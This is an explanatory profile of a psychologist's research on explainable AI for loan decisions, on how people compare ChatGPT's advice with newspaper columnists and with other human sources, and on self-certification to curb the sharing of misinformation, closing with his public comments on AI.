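The prototype leaves Evan to work out which differences between him and the other borrower mattered. The counterfactual explains why the decision was no rather than yes. A computer finds one by searching for the smallest change to his details that would reverse the decision. But the explanation may not include how to make that change, and he may be unable to make it. A directive explanation adds actions he could take to get from his present situation to the one he needs. Singh and colleagues describe finding these actions as a planning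 problem, in which each possible action has a cost and some chance of success.

In a study published in a journal in 2023, Howe and his colleagues analysed the answers of 54 online workers who played the part of a loan officer. For each of 15 applicants, the workers ranked a counterfactual explanation, a directive naming a specific action and a directive naming only a general kind of action. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and kept them similar in length so that people would not just choose the longest. Participants ranked the specific directive first 49% of the time, the general one 26% and the counterfactual 25%.

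Evan's case was among those where participants were most likely to prefer the counterfactual. Many thought that advice to earn more was condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. Singh and colleagues concluded that no single kind of explanation would suit everyone. However, the participants were choosing for imaginary customers, and people who had really been refused a loan might tolerate more bluntness if the advice was useful, or resent it more.

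Researchers often call an explanation actionable without asking the people who would have to act on it. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, tried to replace this guesswork with a questionnaire. It has seven questions, about whether the information:

- is clear
- helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to the person's circumstances
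- is socially appropriate
- allows the person to correct misunderstandings
- points to at least one feasible action
- allows the person to break an action into steps

The question about social appropriateness reflects the earlier complaints about condescension.

The researchers tested the questionnaire on 165 people, using decisions about loans and predictions about whether employees would resign. One group chose the more actionable explanation from each pair they were shown. They favoured directives over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over prototypes. The other group used the questionnaire to rate single explanations, and in both settings their answers to most of the questions differed between directives and prototypes.

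The questionnaire was much worse at separating directives from counterfactuals. They differed significantly on only two of the seven questions in the loan cases and only one in the employee cases. This may be because people who learn that they need an income of $42,000 can think of ways to earn more without help. Or the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference that people notice when they compare the explanations side by side.

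As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the study also measures only whether people think they could act on an explanation. No participant tried to overturn a real decision. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and the 2019 Australian Research Council grant supported it.

Another grant from the council begins in 2026, with the philosopher Sam Baron as leader and Howe and Sonenberg as co-investigators. According to the official summary of the University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the project responds to a complaint from philosophers that counterfactual explanations fail to provide causal understanding. Interventionism is a theory of explanation that tries to provide it. On this theory, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second.

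Evan's case shows why this might matter. The counterfactual changes only his income. But if he raises his income by changing jobs, he loses his five years with his current employer, and a model that counts length of employment might reject him again. An explanation based on what would happen if he took the new job would have to include the loss of those years.

The researchers plan to ask people online to rate how helpful, trustworthy, informative and understandable counterfactual and interventionist explanations are, according to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*. These ratings would bring Howe's work closer to measuring trust directly, but would not show whether people can tell good AI decisions from bad ones.

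## ChatGPT's advice, misinformation and public statements on AI

In 2023 Howe moved from studying how AI systems explain their decisions to studying chatbot advice. Two earlier studies had found that people rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions above physicians'. But the physicians' answers averaged only about 50 words and were mostly meant to inform, so comparing their empathy with ChatGPT's was hardly fair. Howe wanted to compare ChatGPT with people who were trying to be empathetic, so he chose newspaper advice columnists.

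### ChatGPT against the advice columnists

For *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues picked five questions at random from each of ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. On 14 June 2023 they put all 50 questions to ChatGPT, using GPT-4. They started a new session for each question, did not ask for empathy and kept the first answer. They then removed any phrase that identified the writer, such as "I am a chatbot".

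They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one question and both answers, without knowing who had written which, and judged which answer was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better overall. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of the answers and asked which one it was. Finally, they asked participants whether they would want a human or a computer to answer if they sent in a dilemma of their own.

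ChatGPT's advice did better than the columnists' on all five measures. About three-quarters of the participants favoured it, according to Howe's article in The Conversation, *Move over, agony aunt*. The columnists' answers averaged 142 words and ChatGPT's were about twice as long, which may partly explain the preference. The researchers therefore ran a second survey, in which they told ChatGPT to answer each question in fewer words than the columnist had used.

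| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 404 | 401 |
| Average length of ChatGPT's answers | 281 words | 143 words |
| Correctly identified the computer's answer | 54% | 49% |
| Wanted a human to answer their own question | 77% | 85% |

In the second survey, participants again favored ChatGPT's answer on all five measures. The test statistics imply that about 77% found it more complete, 73% found it better overall and 69% found it more empathetic. Participants in both surveys did no better than chance at identifying ChatGPT's answer.

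Howe and his colleagues departed from their preregistered analysis in both surveys. For the first, they had planned simple tests that treat every participant's choice as independent. But about eight people judged the answers to each question, and if the columnist's answer was poor, all eight would tend to favour ChatGPT. The researchers therefore switched to a model that allows for differences between questions. They preregistered that model for the second survey, but their software warned of a problem in fitting it, so they used a version that doesn't allow for those differences. ChatGPT's lead was so large that neither change is likely to matter.

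The design has more important limits. A forced choice shows which answer people preferred but not by how much. The results on the five measures are also not independent, because someone who likes an answer will probably call it both helpful and balanced. Participants judged advice about strangers' problems, and nobody followed it, so the study cannot show whether the advice worked.

Columnists also write to entertain their other readers. In one question, a young marine biologist who studied dolphins in California said she had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains. ChatGPT called her situation "incredibly challenging" and raised the idea of a coastal town near mountains. The columnist began, "What the hell are you talking about?" and told her to pull herself together and try a long-distance relationship. The columnist's reply may be good advice and is more entertaining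 to read, but it is an odd example of a human trying to be empathetic.

Some of the questions dated from as early as November 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have included the columnists' answers. GPT-4 is also an old model now. The surveys measured how people judged its answers in mid-2023, so they can't establish how newer chatbots compare with columnists.

### When people know who wrote the advice

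The participants never learned which answer ChatGPT had written. Howe and colleagues thought that people might have been more willing to take their own problems to a computer if they had known that it wrote the answer they liked, but left this for others to test. Knowing this might instead have made them like the answer less.

Later experiments show that people do think less of the same text when it is labelled as AI-written. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, showed people dating advice written by ChatGPT, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that an online worker had. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated its quality about 0.3 standard deviations lower and its authenticity about 0.6 lower, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

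In two further experiments, people read ChatGPT's advice and also wrote their own. Those who thought another person had written ChatGPT's advice rated its quality higher than that of their own (6.01 versus 5.34). Those who knew the source rated the two about equally (5.60 and 5.47), so knowing the source seems to have removed ChatGPT's advantage. Both groups considered their own advice more authentic.

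The closest test of the question Howe left open used The Ethicist, one of the columns in his study. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen the answers. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of writing by the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, so that the two sets of answers would have a similar style. The 642 participants considered five dilemmas each, in one of three conditions:

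| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma without any advice | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources reduced preference for the AI by about seven percentage points. If the drop had been as small in the 2023 surveys, most participants would still have preferred ChatGPT's answer. But GPT-4's lead over Appiah was small, so the drop put it slightly behind.

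The larger jump, from 27.4% to 46.8%, may partly reflect people warming to AI once they have seen what it can do, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from a change of question. The researchers asked the first group whom they would prefer to get advice from and the others which piece of advice was more useful, and people can find a machine's advice useful while still wanting to talk to a person.

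GPT-4 did much better against Howe's ten columnists than against Appiah, perhaps because a philosopher who takes each dilemma seriously is a harder opponent than a columnist who makes jokes. Matching the style may also have removed some of ChatGPT's usual appeal. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed how well the AI did against him to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training. If he is right, people may like AI advice partly because it tells them what most people would say, although that is not always the advice they need.

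Not every study finds that the source of advice matters much. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) reports a different result from Osborne and Bailey's, as its title indicates. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when it was labelled as coming from a licensed human nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. This is a little worrying, since good medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

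Even trained professionals seem to judge advice by who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to judge answers from a newspaper's mental health column and from a GPT-4 chatbot. Without knowing the sources, the clinicians rated the chatbot higher on two of three kinds of empathy and about the same on scientific quality. They guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time. When they thought an expert had written an answer, they preferred it 93.55% of the time, regardless of who had actually written it.

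Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. But the clinicians were not told who had written each answer, so they were guessing, and they may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. The experiments in which researchers assigned the labels are better evidence of bias.

In a Norwegian study by Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, 123 people aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals rated answers to young people's questions from GPT-4 and from professionals, again without being told the source of each answer. The young people found ChatGPT's answers more relevant and useful. The professionals had no strong preference, and often complained that ChatGPT's answers were too detailed or lacked empathy. Ratings from Mechanical Turk workers are therefore weak evidence of what experts would think of the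 same advice.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that may explain why Howe's participants preferred ChatGPT's answers but wanted a human adviser for themselves. The analysis separated studies of bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from studies of people deciding whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for human or AI advice. People making a decision generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little to do with them.

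Within a few minutes, Howe's participants judged a stranger's problem and then imagined having one of their own. Howe suggested in The Conversation that they may have wanted a human adviser because a chatbot cannot feel emotion. That is plausible, but the survey did not collect their reasons. Participants also did not have to choose an adviser, so the survey measured stated preference rather than reliance.

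### Making people vouch for what they share

Most of Howe's recent experiments concern misinformation spread by ordinary people. People share even posts they don't believe, perhaps to gain followers, amuse their friends or show which side they are on. Reminding them to think about accuracy won't help much if they already know the post is false.

In *Self-certification* (2024), Howe, Perfors and colleagues tested a stricter rule that let users share a post only after stating that it was true. Users could lie, but the researchers expected that most would not want to.

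In the first experiment, 149 American online workers used a simulated social network. They saw 20 posts about the war in Ukraine, half true and half false, and tried to gain as many followers as possible. Each post they shared gained them about 100 followers, whether or not it was true. One group just decided what to share. Another first had to judge whether each post was true, but could share it either way. The third could share only the posts they had judged true.

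The researchers measured sharing discernment, which is the percentage of true posts people shared minus the percentage of false posts they shared. Self-certification raised discernment by 17 percentage points compared with the first group. Judging accuracy without the rule raised it by only 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

Self-certification also reduced overall sharing by about 15 points. Together, the two figures imply that people shared false posts about 24 points less often and true posts about 7 points less often. The rule let people share everything they believed, but it could also stop them from sharing true posts that they doubted.

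For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats and showed them the political posts that people in an earlier test had most wanted to share. This time self-certification alone raised discernment by only 7 points, because participants believed almost 40% of the false posts and could honestly certify them. Telling people whether each post was true did not significantly raise discernment, because they still shared posts they knew were false. Combining the two measures raised it by 29 points.

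A third experiment, with 434 people, used the judgment of a crowd because experts cannot check every post. Anyone who tried to share a post that most earlier participants had thought false saw a warning and had to state that the post was accurate before sharing it. This raised discernment by 23 points. A short lesson on spotting false news raised it by 22 points, while a reminder about accuracy had no effect.

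The crowd judged every post correctly, which a real crowd is unlikely to do. The researchers had told its members which news sources were reliable, and every false post came from an unreliable source. The extra step applied only to false posts, so true posts could spread freely. If the crowd had wrongly doubted some true posts, people would have had to vouch for those too.

Howe and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Participants weren't sharing posts with real people, and the instruction to seek followers may have made them behave unnaturally. The rule also prevented people from sharing a false post to warn others about it. The researchers found no sign that participants lied to get around the rule, but someone spreading falsehoods for money or for a foreign government would have much more reason to lie.

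Howe, Perfors and colleagues had already become more cautious about the method. In the 2023 conference version, *Self-Censorship Appears to be an Effective Way of Reducing the Spread*, they used a less attractive name for it and thought it could work without fact-checking. By 2024 they recommended always combining it with crowdsourced checks.

It is unclear how well even the combination would work on a real platform. The University of Melbourne's *Inquiry into Civics Education, Engagement and Participation in Australia* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary committee with input from Howe, cites a meta-analysis that found fact-checking has weak effects on beliefs, which become negligible as studies get more realistic.

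Howe has also studied whether truth or falsehood has the advantage to begin with. "Truth over falsehood", a 2025 paper by Nicolas Fay, Howe and four colleagues, reports experiments on what persuades and spreads. As its title indicates, the results favoured truth. Participants in the first self-certification experiment also shared true posts about 35 points more often than false ones, but they knew which sources were unreliable.

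### What Howe has said about AI

In a November 2023 article in The Conversation, Howe wrote that later versions of ChatGPT seemed to give better personal advice than professional columnists. This went a little further than his surveys, which showed only that people thought the advice was better. He did not suggest that chatbots should replace therapists or other professional advisers, partly because some had given potentially dangerous advice. But he thought that well-designed chatbots might one day be useful alongside therapy, once researchers had dealt with several problems.

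The May 2024 parliamentary submission gives the University of Melbourne's position, and Howe was one of its eight contributors. It warns that bots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) make it hard to know what is real. Bots can repeat a claim many times, and people tend to believe what they hear often. The submission treats legislation as a last resort, because a broad law against false information could damage democracy. It suggests the government could focus on deepfakes, where there is less room to argue about what is true. It also proposes tools, possibly using AI, to help people check where information comes from.

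The committee repeated the university's point about deepfakes in its own report, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Media literacy and civic engagement*. Besides his reports for the prime minister's department, Howe has given expert evidence to several government inquiries, according to his University of Melbourne biography.

Howe and Micomonaco (2025) discussed elections, vaccines and the tobacco industry without mentioning AI in *Disinformation damages democracy, but perhaps not in the way you think*, an April 2025 article for Pursuit, the university's magazine. They argued that disinformation may shift a few votes but does more harm by changing what a society takes to be true and making people doubt good science.

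Howe spoke about AI at more length in October 2025, in *Why is misinformation so powerful?*, an episode of his school's podcast, PsychTalks. He expected AI to change the fight against misinformation without making it easier or harder overall. He said networks of bots now coordinate in more human ways, and some bots act as "sleepers", befriending a person for perhaps six months before trying to influence their vote. Self-certification would do little against such accounts, since it depends on users being reluctant to lie.

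He also saw ways AI could help. Researchers are using it to detect networks of bots, and language models can sometimes talk people out of conspiracy theories. He thought they often do this better than humans because they can discuss a theory in as much detail as its believers. He added that the effects so far were not very large, but that they did last. He also advised listeners not to depend on search engines, because the AI's combined answer may not match reality.

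There is no known public statement by Howe on AI alignment or on catastrophic risk from AI.
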